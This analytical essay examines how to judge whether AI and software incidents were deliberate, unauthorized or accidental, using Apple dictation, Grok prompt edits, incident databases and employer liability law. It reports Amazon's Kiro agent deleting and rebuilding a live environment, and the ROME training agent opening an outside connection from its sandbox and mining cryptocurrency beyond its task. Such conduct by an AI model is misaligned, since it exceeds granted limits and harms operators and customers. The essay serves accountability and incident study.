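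"Racist" and "Trump" have very little sound in common. "Racist" has two syllables, opens with an "r" and a long "a", and contains two "s" sounds, while "Trump" has one syllable, a short "u" and no "s". A recogniser that had heard only the start of "racist" might reasonably guess "race" or "Ray". In MacRumors's tests, phones sometimes showed "Rhett" or "Rouch" first, which are the kind of mistakes one would expect from Apple's explanation. iClarified's *Apple Dictation Transcribes 'Racist' as 'Trump'* (2025) also found that the other wrong words sounded closer to "racist" than "Trump" did.

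Peter Bell, professor of speech technology at Edinburgh University, told the BBC that Apple's account was "just not plausible" and that the fault "probably points to somebody that's got access to the process". His remarks appear in TechRadar's *iPhones are replacing 'Trump' with 'racist' during dictation*, whose title reverses the two words. According to a paraphrase of his reasoning in *iPhone Dictation Replaces 'Racist' with 'Trump'*, from the small technology site Infopackets, a recogniser might confuse such different words in some languages, but Apple's English model should be far too accurate for that.

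John Burkey, who used to work on Apple's voice assistant Siri and was still in touch with the team, told The New York Times that the trouble seemed to begin after an update to Apple's servers and that it "smells like a serious prank". He was unsure only whether somebody had slipped the change into the data or into the code. One of his reasons, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple blames ‘phonetic overlap’ for iOS dictation replacing ‘racist’ with ‘Trump’*, was that the word corrected itself, which he took as a sign that the issue was not just technical.

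That last reason is weak, because dictation software routinely corrects itself. *Partial Rewriting for Multi-Stage ASR* (Bruguier, Qiu and He, 2023) describes a Google system in which a small, fast model writes provisional words as the person speaks. A larger model runs about 0.9 seconds behind, which lets it use the sounds that follow each word, and produces the final text. In the Google team's dictation tests, later output changed about 15% of the words already on display. Apple's system may work differently, but it is normal for this kind of software to show a wrong word briefly and then replace it. If anything, the correction is evidence against a crude rule that swapped one word for the other in the finished text, because the finished text was right.

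Other observations also fit a crude rule badly. "Trump" appeared only some of the time, and Fox News found that the phone sometimes offered "reinhold" and "you", although "you" sounds nothing like "racist". The Wall Street Journal found that "rampant" and "rampage" could produce "Trump" too. 9to5Mac thought this lent some credence to Apple, but the blogger mjtsai (2025) pointed out in *Phonetic Overlap* that "rampage" does overlap with "Trump", since both contain an "r", a short vowel, an "m" and a "p". A phonetic explanation that works for "rampage" doesn't necessarily work for "racist".

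The fault could have been accidental even if Apple's explanation about the sounds is wrong. AppleInsider suggested that "Trump" and "racist" often appear close together in the text used to train dictation software, because so many people discuss whether Trump is a racist. This might make a model more likely to write one word when a user says the other. But training on words that appear side by side mostly leads a model to predict the second after the first, not to substitute one for the other. The association had also existed for years, so it can't by itself explain why the fault appeared that week.

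A recogniser may also have a list of names to favour, since names are rare in ordinary speech and easy to miss. If the list has too much influence, the recogniser writes a listed name when the speaker said something else. *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes* (2025) treats this "over-biasing" as a standard problem and tests for it with lists of people, places and organisations. The paper has no connection with Apple, and there is no public evidence that such a list was involved. An update that gave "Trump" too much weight would explain why the name appeared suddenly, intermittently and in response to several words.

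An employee could have produced the same effect by raising the weight of "Trump" as a joke. The fault would have begun with the server update whether the change was careless or mischievous, so the update doesn't show which explanation is right. Apple told the Associated Press on Wednesday that it was rolling out a fix, and the agency could not reproduce the fault that day. Engineers can undo either kind of update that quickly, so the speed of the recovery doesn't settle the question either.

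Bell's and Burkey's doubts therefore weaken Apple's account of the mechanism more than the idea of an accident. If an employee did do it, Apple described an unauthorized change as an artefact, the reverse of what critics suspect of xAI. Apple had a reason to prefer that explanation. In the same week, it announced plans to invest more than $500 billion in the United States while Trump was threatening tariffs on imports, and it probably didn't want to announce that an employee had used its phones to insult him.

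### Amazon's coding agent and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for some customers in mainland China. The affected service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported what had caused the outage, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes without anyone intervening, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment in which the service runs. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

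Amazon replied on Friday 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It stressed how small the event was and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

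TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two accounts are compatible, because an event can have more than one cause. Suppose a farmhand leaves a gate open and a horse wanders onto the road, causing an accident. The accident would not have happened if the gate had been shut or if the horse had stayed in the field. The open gate and the horse's wandering are both causes, so a farmer who mentions only the gate has said nothing false.

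In the Financial Times' account, the December outage had the same structure. Kiro carried out the deletion but could not have done so without the permissions. People tend to call whichever contribution surprises them more "the cause". Amazon found the permissions surprising, but an outsider may be more surprised that software would tear down a working system to change it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, focused on the permissions, as Amazon did. She told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, and that nobody, "AI or not", should have that much access without review by a colleague.

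Amazon's best argument was that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage. This is true, and a good reason to fix the permissions. But it shows only that a person could have caused the outage, and Gizmodo objected that no person did. To show that Kiro made no difference, Amazon would need to know how often engineers with the same access and task choose to delete everything. If they almost never do, handing the task to the agent made the outage much more likely. The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is relevant, but Amazon sells the tool.

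The remedies suggest that Amazon took both causes seriously. It made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which guards against bad permissions whoever uses them. According to Jacobs, it also gave staff extra training in its AI tools, which would be odd if the AI's involvement had been pure coincidence.

It is less clear what happened in a second incident. Three employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told reporters that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which sounds like an admission that something had happened. In its own statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be accurate if the incident affected only a system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS, but the company did not explain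 this.

Nobody has accused the engineer of breaking the rules, though "user error" might also suggest that. Amazon was encouraging staff to use such tools and reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use them at least weekly. It is also unclear who the "user" was, since the person who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions. Nobody wanted the outage, so in the sense used here it was an artefact, although a human mistake helped to cause it. xAI's explanation for Grok also blamed a person, but one who had meant to change the chatbot's answers. Classifying both cases as "human cause" would hide that difference in intent.

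Amazon had a commercial reason to focus on the permission settings. It had launched Kiro the previous July and was selling it as an agent that could work with some independence. A badly set permission is a routine problem with a known fix, but customers might decide against buying Kiro if they heard that it had chosen to delete a live system.

### The training agent that looked like an intruder

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case in which the team first made the opposite mistake and had the records to correct it. The paper introduces ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code to complete tasks. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. In each training episode, the agent attempted a task inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions from doing harm outside.

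Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, suspecting either misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside break-in. Both guesses were reasonable, since intruders often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers.

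The violations then recurred intermittently, with no obvious pattern, over several training runs. Staff compared the firewall's alert times with their system and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, they found that the agent itself had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened a connection through which an outside computer could reach the server, and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the task instructions or necessary for the tasks.

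An intruder working independently of the training would have had no reason to be active only during certain episodes. Suppose, as an invented example, that suspicious episodes filled a tenth of the time. If the alerts were unrelated to them, the chance that five separate alerts would all fall inside that tenth would be one in 100,000. The comparison works only for a specific kind of episode, because busy servers are nearly always running some episode, and a match with "training in general" would have been very weak evidence.

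Timing alone would have left some doubt, because the alerts would also have matched the episodes if the agent had run a software package in which an outsider had hidden malicious code. The logs largely rule this out because they record the agent issuing the commands. They would not completely rule out instructions planted in a file the agent read. The paper's account of the incident reproduces none of the logs, so readers have to rely on the team's description.

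The first guess may also have been partly right. The paper describes the team's sandbox software as restricting each sandbox's network access, but doesn't explain how the traffic still got out far enough for a firewall elsewhere to catch it. If the restrictions were missing or too loose, somebody's configuration was also a cause, as it was at Amazon.

The ROME team first suspected people, then found that its own model was responsible. The team describes the agent's behaviour as "unauthorized", which is accurate in the everyday sense, but no employee had altered the system without approval, so the behaviour was an artefact of training. At ByteDance, according to former colleagues, the team spent months unsure whether to blame the machines or the code before finding that an intern was responsible. When a company statement mentions only "unauthorized" activity, as xAI's did in May 2025, readers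 now have one more reason to ask whether a person or the system was the cause.

### Interests, clocks and shared accounts

Whether a company benefits more from blaming a person or the system depends on the case. Apple had reason to prefer a fault in the machine, because the alternative was an employee mocking the president. Amazon had reason to prefer human error, because it was selling the machine. The ROME team had reasons both for and against blaming its agent. Admitting that the agent had misbehaved was awkward because the team had already put ROME into a product, but the episode also made the agent look capable and gave the team a reason to present its new safety training. It therefore makes more sense for an outsider to ask which explanation would have harmed the company least, and to want better evidence for that one, than to assume that companies blame software to protect their staff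 or blame junior staff to protect their managers.

Apple and Amazon very probably hold records like those that settled the ROME case. Apple could compare the first reports of the fault with the time and contents of the server update, and see who had submitted each part of the update. Amazon could check whether Kiro or a person issued the command to delete the environment.

That check is complicated because an agent often works through the account of the person who started it. Amazon's remark about the engineer's permissions suggests that Kiro did so here. If so, an access log would show the engineer's name beside the deletion whether the engineer or Kiro issued the command, and only Kiro's own log could show which one did. The ROME team had both kinds of record and matched them by time. xAI published the time of the May 2025 edit to Grok, about 3:15 a.m., but no record of whose account made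 it, so nobody outside the company had a record to match that time against.

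## What evidence can confirm an unauthorized change

Without xAI's internal records, outsiders have to rely on Grok's replies, its descriptions of its own instructions and the prompts the company publishes. This material can often show which layer a behaviour came from, but very little about who approved a change, which is the part of xAI's explanation that most needs checking.

### Finding the layer from a chatbot's replies

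The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a symptom appears after 90% of bad prompt edits and 30% of bad training changes. The ratio is 3, so anyone who sees the symptom should triple the odds of a prompt edit relative to a training change. A symptom that is equally common after both has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them.

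| Sign | After a prompt edit | After a change in training | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Sudden, on any day | Sudden, but with a new model | Companies may release a new model and a new prompt together |
| Spread | Only products that use that prompt | Every product that uses those weights | A prompt can hide a trained habit in one product |
| Context | Any subject, if the instruction is general | Usually strongest near whatever training rewarded | A narrow instruction affects only a few questions |
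| Wording | The same points in replies to unrelated questions | Favourite words or a recurring tone | Retrieved posts can supply repeated phrases |
| Reversal | Minutes to hours | About a day to restore an old model, weeks to retrain | A new prompt line can suppress a trained habit quickly |

A sudden change in behaviour is stronger evidence of a prompt edit when no new model was released around the same time, because new weights also go live on a particular day. ChatGPT's "goblin" habit grew after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, whereas Grok's "white genocide" replies came between the releases of Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July.

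The most useful sign is probably whether the fault appears across products that use the same model, but someone has to check this while the fault is still happening. On the afternoon of 14 May 2025, anyone could have asked both the bot on X and Grok's own app the same baseball question. If only the bot had brought up South Africa, the model's weights would have been an unlikely cause.

A quick recovery can also be misleading, because a change to the prompt can curb behaviour that comes from the model. xAI restrained Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions by adding a line to the prompt, although it attributed the searches to the model itself.

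These signs also overlap. An abrupt start and an end within hours are two signs, but both follow from something being live for a short time. If each has a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying them to get 25 exaggerates the case for a prompt edit.

Even a clear result shows only whether the behaviour came from the model's weights or from text in its input, not how that text got there. In July 2025 a code update added old instructions to Grok's input, and the effect looked just like a prompt edit to users. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mentions a similar suggestion about the May incident, that the South Africa command came in through a peripheral tool. Grok's replies could hardly rule that out.

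### Why the replies can't show who approved the change

A model receives the text of an instruction but not the record of who approved it. Suppose Musk orders a sentence added to Grok's prompt on Monday, and on Tuesday a junior engineer secretly adds the same sentence to an identical prompt. Users will get the same range of replies on both days. Once we know what the edit was, the replies are equally likely whether a manager ordered it or an employee acted alone, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that a manager ordered the edit should still think so after reading ten thousand replies.

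The content of an edit can be weak evidence of whether it was authorized, since managers are more likely to order some changes than others. A saboteur would be unlikely to add an instruction that protects Musk, but such an instruction is about as likely to appear if an employee was trying to please him as if a manager ordered it (a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1).

### Asking the model about its instructions

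AI Futures Project reproduces the text that Grok gave as its May instruction. The text instructs Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, to acknowledge the complexity of the issue, and to include this perspective "even if the query is unrelated". If the text is genuine, it explains both Grok's hedging and its remarks under baseball videos. It would also mean that the off-topic replies were intended, rather than an accident of clumsy wording as Golbeck had supposed.

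But the same essay warns that Grok's text could be a hallucination. A chatbot asked to explain its strange replies can make up an instruction that would have produced them, so the text's close fit with the replies is weak evidence that it is real. A better test would be to put the text into the prompt of the same version of Grok 3 and ask about baseball. If the off-topic replies returned, the text would probably be close to the original instruction, though other wordings might have had a similar effect.

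A model's own account of its instructions can be hard to interpret. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy to show its system prompt. It refused, and when the user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, it answered "Yes". Willison first reported this as a retreat from xAI's openness, then added that the refusal might be a display fault, because the prompt apparently contains formatting tags that the interface doesn't show properly. Another user had got what looked like the prompt by asking Grok to replace those tags.

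That didn't settle the matter either. Willison pointed out that Grok 4 Heavy might have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. So the "Yes" may have been false, and the text that seemed to clear xAI may have belonged to a different version. Users couldn't tell, because they couldn't see enough of how the model had reached its answers.

Publishing prompts makes this problem a little worse. Once a prompt is online, a chatbot with web search can quote it even if the chatbot isn't running on it. Users can test a model's account by turning search off, starting fresh conversations and checking whether the same wording comes back. Matching answers would be decent evidence of what the prompt says, but not of who approved it.

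### What the published prompts leave out

GitHub keeps a history of saved changes, called commits, to xAI's published prompts. Each commit shows the lines added or removed, with a date and a name. This history helps readers trace edits that xAI wants to show. Willison could link to the July 2025 commits that added instructions for Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis, and he noticed when the company later added "even when asked" to a related instruction.

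The repository's commit history began too late to record the May edit. In isaacfrond's thread *X Reveals Grok System Prompt*, an anonymous commenter complained that the repository had only one commit, so readers could not see how the prompt had changed before xAI published it. The July incident also showed that the repository does not always contain the instructions Grok is running on.

Commit dates can also be faked. In 2026 Willison made a repository out of Anthropic's old prompts and gave the commits fake dates so he could browse the changes in order. He did this openly and for a harmless purpose, but a company could do the same to make a history look older than it is. The name on a commit may not be the name of the person who approved the edit in the live product.

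A prompt repository leaves out the posts that Grok retrieves, most of the surrounding code and everything done in fine-tuning. AI Futures Project argues that a company with a patient plan to sway public opinion would use fine-tuning, because the result would be subtler and the public prompt would show no sign of it. It therefore wants companies to publish both the prompt and the document that sets out the values they train into a model. Outsiders know little about how xAI trains Grok. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gives xAI zero for disclosing the main sources of training data from its own products.

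The essay also argues that ordinary corporate law, ideally with whistleblower protections, would stop a company from publishing a false prompt, since regulators and investors punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. That seems right about deliberate fraud, but corporate law helps much less when a company simply stops updating the published prompt.

xAI seems to have done just that. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which compares eight AI companies, credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly and noted its commitment to keep them updated. Of the other seven, only Anthropic published the prompts of its leading chatbot. But xAI's GitHub page shows that the company left the repository alone from 2 September 2025 until at least late October. It made another update on 18 November, the day after it released Grok 4.1. In September 2026 xAI's page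 still listed that as the latest one, although the company had updated other repositories that month. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an independent tracker's page, agrees with the November date.

By then almost ten months had passed, and xAI had released Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6. The published Grok 3 prompt opened with the model's name and version number, so a new model would normally need at least one edit. The repository therefore almost certainly lacks the prompts now in use. It also can't help explain Grok's extravagant praise of Musk, which users reported two days after the last update. If xAI edited the prompt to stop the praise, it didn't publish the edit. In spring 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

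### Ranking the evidence

For the question of authority, the available kinds of evidence can be put in a rough order, from weakest to strongest:

1. A company statement costs little to make, and outsiders usually can't check it.
2. Published text shows what the instruction was, but not who wanted it.
3. An authenticated change log, one that staff can't alter afterwards, shows whose account made the edit and who signed it off. It would miss a spoken order.
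4. A named person who has faced consequences can answer questions and contradict the company. Some companies do punish scapegoats, so a dismissal alone is not enough.
5. Sworn testimony carries penalties for lying. Its value depends on what the witness knows, as Horn's evidence about Volkswagen showed.
6. An independent audit lets an outsider compare the logs with messages and interviews, without the company choosing what to disclose.

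This ranking of evidence is approximate. A good log is better evidence than a named engineer who refuses to talk, as Google's did. The ranking also applies mainly when a company denies having wanted the change. When Musk publicly promised to fix one of Grok's answers by morning and the answer changed, his promise was enough to show that he had wanted the change.

| Case | Strongest public evidence | What it establishes about approval |
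|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's defeat device | Criminal investigation and guilty pleas | More than "a couple of software engineers" were involved; how far up the knowledge went is unsettled |
| Google Street View | Regulator's inquiry, without the engineer's testimony | A manager approved the design document; managers deny knowing what it contained |
| ByteDance's intern | Named person, his public admission and a court ruling under appeal | He interfered without permission |
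| Trump's Twitter account | Named person and his own account | No sign that a manager asked him to do it |
| Grok's political edits, early July 2025 | Published text and Musk's public promises | xAI approved them |
| Grok's Hitler posts, July 2025 | Published text and xAI's summary of its tests | Only xAI's word that the old instructions returned by accident |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, and its "MechaHitler" surname | Published fixes; visible searches for the first | No sign that anyone ordered either |
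| Grok's misinformation line, February 2025 | Text that users extracted, and Babuschkin's posts | Only Babuschkin's word that the employee asked nobody |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Company statement | Only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized |
| Grok's Holocaust replies, May 2025 | Grok's own explanation | Nothing |
| Grok's praise of Musk, November 2025 | Musk's post | Nothing |
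| Grok's false poll report, April 2026 | An election watcher's tracing of the source | No sign that anyone at xAI intended it |
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | The team's description of its logs | The agent acted outside its instructions |
| ChatGPT's flattery and goblins | OpenAI's statements, with test results for the goblins | OpenAI approved the update and the reward, but apparently not the behaviour |
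| Apple's dictation fault | Company statement, which a speech expert disputes | Nothing |
| Amazon's outage | Company statement and four anonymous sources | The engineer had the necessary access, though more than expected |

xAI has not backed either of its claims about unauthorized changes with anything above the second level. It could do better at little cost. For the May edit it could release the log entry with the name blacked out, leaving the person's job title, the time and the missing review visible.

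A review by the board of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, would be a poor substitute for an outside audit. The company's *S-1/A*, an amended filing made before it sold shares to the public, states that Musk's shares let him elect a majority of the directors. SpaceX also planned to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules. Directors can still be conscientious, but critics would have reason to doubt a finding that cleared Musk.

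### Courts, investors and regulators

As of October 2026, no court or regulator appears to have tested xAI's account of the February and May edits. The closest lawsuit concerns the Hitler posts of July. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in a California court on 9 June, alleges that xAI fired its former engineer Devin Kim in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

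Kim's lawyers dispute xAI's explanation of the Hitler posts, which they summarise as "bad code". They blame "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" that the company meant to overcome a possible bias in its Grok 4 models. xAI also blamed instructions, so the two sides differ over whether those instructions were in use by accident or because someone at xAI was trying to correct Grok's politics.

Kim may well know something about this. According to the complaint, he had been studying Grok's political bias since about June 2025 and had led the creation of an internal tool that researchers used to inspect models and automate their deployment. But his lawyers cite no document about the July instructions and don't name anyone who wrote or released them. Their reference to Grok 4 is also odd, since xAI released that model the day after the posts. The model may already have been running on X, or the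 lawyers may have confused two events.

Kim's complaint contains allegations, not findings, and he has a stake in the result because he wants damages and lost share compensation, so it is much weaker evidence than sworn testimony. It could lead to such testimony, since lawyers might question the several colleagues it names. But the case is about why xAI dismissed Kim, and the complaint doesn't mention the February or May edits, so the lawyers may have no reason to ask about them.

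SpaceX's prospectus for its planned share sale is another possible source of evidence, because American securities law requires a company to warn investors of serious risks, but it is unlikely to show who approved a line in a prompt in 2025. The prospectus disclosed that agencies around the world were investigating matters such as advertising, consumer protection and harmful content, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* adds that they included investigations into sexual deepfakes of minors. One investor group complained about omissions concerning xAI, but Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes objections about staff departures and whether SpaceX should consider reducing the value of xAI in its accounts. The approval of one line in a prompt is a small matter compared with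 these.

French prosecutors and the European Commission have also been investigating X and Grok. They have far better access to internal documents than reporters do, but neither seems to have published a finding about who approved the edits.

New AI laws probably wouldn't force a company to report a similar edit. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The closest category is unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Editing a prompt doesn't change the weights, and nobody has linked the February or May edits to physical harm. New York's RAISE Act also mainly targets catastrophic harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a political instruction.

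The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer. The Future of Life Institute quotes Measure 7.1, which requires companies that sign the safety chapter to include in a report on each model its system prompt and the principles they intend it to follow. A regulator could compare that text with the model's later behaviour. But the measure doesn't require a log of edits or the names of the people who approved them, and an edit that lasts only a few hours could easily be made and reversed between two versions of the report.

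## Whether to count an unauthorized change as deliberate design

According to Babuschkin's account of February 2025, an xAI employee deliberately added the line about Musk and Trump without asking anyone, and the company removed it once users complained. Even if this account is true, anyone counting how often companies design their chatbots' odd behaviour would have to decide whether to include this case. It counts as designed if an employee's intent is enough, but not if the company has to have chosen the behaviour.

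### Four scoring rules

One rule counts an unauthorized line in a system prompt as design because somebody meant it. Outsiders can usually apply this rule without the company's records, since somebody must have written a new English sentence in the prompt, even if nobody knows who. Companies would also struggle to exploit the rule, because blaming an employee wouldn't remove a case from the count. But it treats a saboteur and a chief executive alike. If an angry engineer slipped ten slanted instructions into a careful company's chatbot before quitting, the count would make the company look like a habitual manipulator.

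People who ask whether a company designed something mostly want to know about the company, including what it is likely to do next. This is the best argument for counting the line as not designed, since the organisation didn't choose it. If the employee acted alone, the episode is evidence about xAI's controls on who can edit the prompt, but only weak evidence about what its managers want from Grok. But this rule groups a sentence somebody wrote on purpose with ChatGPT's goblins, which nobody wanted. It also makes the score depend on a fact that usually only the company knows. A company that had ordered a slant and got caught could have the case counted as not designed by posting a statement on X blaming an employee.

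Giving unauthorized changes their own category separates them from both deliberate design and training artefacts, which is useful because the remedies differ. If Babuschkin is right, tighter access would have prevented the February edit, but it would have done nothing about the goblins. It is hard to decide which cases belong in the category, because most of the evidence would come from companies with a reason to want their cases there. The category could fill up with claims that nobody had checked. It would also group sabotage with over-eager attempts to help.

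The last option is to drop the single label and record intent and authority separately. A coder would note whether anyone intended the behaviour, and then whether that person had permission or orders, or enter "authority unverified". The February line would be recorded as intended, authority unverified. This keeps a well-supported fact separate from a poorly supported one, and anyone can still apply one of the other rules to the same records later. But someone who needs a single percentage must still decide how to count the unverified cases, and there would be many of them.

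For a database, separate records seem clearly best. They lose the least information, and a coder who learns more about who approved an edit can change one entry without reclassifying the whole case.

### What an employer answers for

Courts have long had to decide when an employee's act counts as the employer's, because people harmed by an employee often sue the company. Many American judges draw on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of legal principles by the judges, lawyers and professors of the American Law Institute. The Restatement isn't a statute, but courts can adopt parts of it, as Arizona's Supreme Court did with section 7.07 in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc*.

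An employer is liable for the wrongs employees commit "within the scope of employment", a basic principle reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Under section 7.07, employees are within that scope when they do assigned work or when their conduct is otherwise subject to the employer's control, as Employer-Employee Law's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008) explains. They are outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The previous Restatement similarly required employees to be motivated at least partly by performing work for the employer, according to Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008).

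What the employee was trying to do therefore matters much more than whether anyone had approved it. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round on time is breaking the company's rules but still working for it. If the same driver borrows the van for a cousin's wedding and hits somebody on the way, the company has a much better chance of escaping liability. The company can be liable even if the employee's effort to help the business fails, as it does when a driver crashes during a delivery.

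If we accept the February claim, the change fits this test fairly well. Babuschkin said that the employee thought the change would help, but The Decoder also reported him saying that it was "obviously not in line with our values". For this test, the employee's motive matters more than the company's values. Someone who edits xAI's prompt in the hope of reducing bad publicity about Grok is trying to serve xAI, even if clumsily. xAI also controlled the prompt, as it showed by removing the line. An employee who wanted only to please Musk personally would be a harder case, but a partial wish to help the company would probably be enough.

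So if the February line had wronged somebody in a way a court recognises, xAI would probably have been liable. It isn't obvious who that would be. A user who got a one-sided answer about misinformation could fairly complain but probably couldn't sue.

In a post quoted by Windows Central, Babuschkin told critics that they were "over-indexing on an employee pushing a change". His sympathetic account of the employee is weaker as a legal defence than a hostile one would have been. The British supermarket chain Morrisons was helped in its defence by the fact that its employee meant to harm it.

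Andrew Skelton's job on Morrisons' internal audit team gave him access to the company's payroll data. In November 2013 he copied the data to a USB stick, according to New Law Journal (2020). He later put it on a file-sharing website and sent it to newspapers, posing as a concerned member of the public who had found it online. More than 5,500 employees whose details he had disclosed sought damages from Morrisons. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal found the company liable for what Skelton had done.

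The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts on 1 April 2020 in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020). According to UKSC Blog's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, the court reasoned that Skelton's disclosure was not part of his "field of activities" because he was not authorised to make it. He was also pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business. His job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make his employer liable.

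On Babuschkin's account, the February employee, like Skelton, had access but no permission for this particular use, though the two had different motives. xAI gave no motive for the May 2025 edit, so nobody can apply the test. Skelton would be a close comparison if VentureBeat's suggestion of a disgruntled employee were right, but the case would look more like February if somebody was trying to make Grok agree with the boss.

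An organisation can also ratify an act afterwards. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, it does so by affirming the act, either explicitly or through conduct that reasonably implies consent, and the law then treats the act as if it had been authorized from the start. In both cases, xAI instead quickly removed the text and disowned it. If xAI had found either instruction and left it in place for three months, the word "unauthorized" would have been much harder to defend.

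### Why liability does not settle intent

A court could hold xAI liable for the February line without finding that xAI wanted it. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains that an employer is answerable for an employee's carelessness whether or not it was careless itself in hiring or supervision. This kind of liability is meant to compensate victims and give companies a reason to supervise their staff, and neither aim depends on what the company intended. If a bakery's driver knocks over a cyclist, the bakery may owe damages even though it did not plan the collision.

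An employer can also avoid liability for an employee's deliberate act. Skelton intended to publish the payroll data, but Morrisons owed the claimants nothing for it. xAI could therefore win a case over a deliberate edit, or lose one over an edit that no manager wanted.

The employee's motive is still worth recording, even for someone with no interest in lawsuits. If the employee added a slanted line to help, rather than out of a vendetta, the change shows what at least one person on the staff thought the company would like.

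### How incident collections code the Grok cases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures and assign standard codes to them. The AI Incident Database uses codes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The repository's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem (entity), whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal (intent), and whether it happened before or after deployment (timing). Each field also has an "Other" option.

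The AI Incident Database codes the South Africa replies of May 2025 (*Incident 1072*) as "Human", "Intentional" and "Post-deployment". It codes the Hitler posts of July (*Incident 1146*) as "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment". Its *xAI* page lists both cases, among others, but the database does not seem to have an entry for the February line.

In practice, the May codes count a change as intentional if anyone intended it. They would be the same if Musk had dictated the instruction himself, because the taxonomy doesn't record whether the person making a change had the authority to do so. The July codes are defensible on xAI's account, since nobody seems to have expected praise of Hitler. But listing "AI" as the main cause leaves out the people who wrote the old instructions and released the update that brought them back. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting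 that many risks arise from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, and they coded 21% of risks as "Other".

The word "Intentional" can also mislead someone who reads it as "designed by the maker". *MIT*, the AI Incident Database page that defines the codes, lists 416 of 988 incidents as intentional. But 283 of the 988 fall under malicious actors and misuse, which includes fraud committed with somebody else's AI. Such fraud is deliberate, but the company that built the model did not plan it. The counts also show that the intent field doesn't record whose intent it refers to. Only 289 incidents have "Human" or "Other" as their entity, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must have "AI" as the main cause. The code alone does not show which of those may be systems that people built to deceive and which may be systems that people misused.

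Software assigned these codes, and both Grok entries carry the label "Machine-Classified". There is some evidence that software does this competently. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers and eight language models classified ten incidents from the database. The causal taxonomy was the easiest part for the models, and all of them agreed with the reviewers' consensus more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and because the reviewers had instructions to use only the news reports, the pilot measured whether people and models interpreted the reports the same way, not whether the reports were accurate.

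That matters for Grok because some press reports were wrong. A CNN article, one of the 22 reports attached to the May entry, says Musk's company blamed a "rogue employee", but the phrase came from the chatbot. A careful reader who relied on that article would have coded the case as human and intentional, with no reason to mark anything as unverified.

The OECD runs a similar monitor with summaries written by AI. *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025) classifies the February case as misuse because Grok "was programmed to ignore certain sources". *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025) calls the May case a "glitch" and describes the chatbot as "malfunctioning". xAI had given much the same explanation for both, so someone who searched the monitor for deliberate manipulation would probably find the February case and miss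 the May one. The February entry lists the harm, the people affected and the industries concerned, but has no field for who approved the instruction.

### Between an order and a lone act

Even with good records, some cases would be hard to score, because authority is not always a matter of yes or no.

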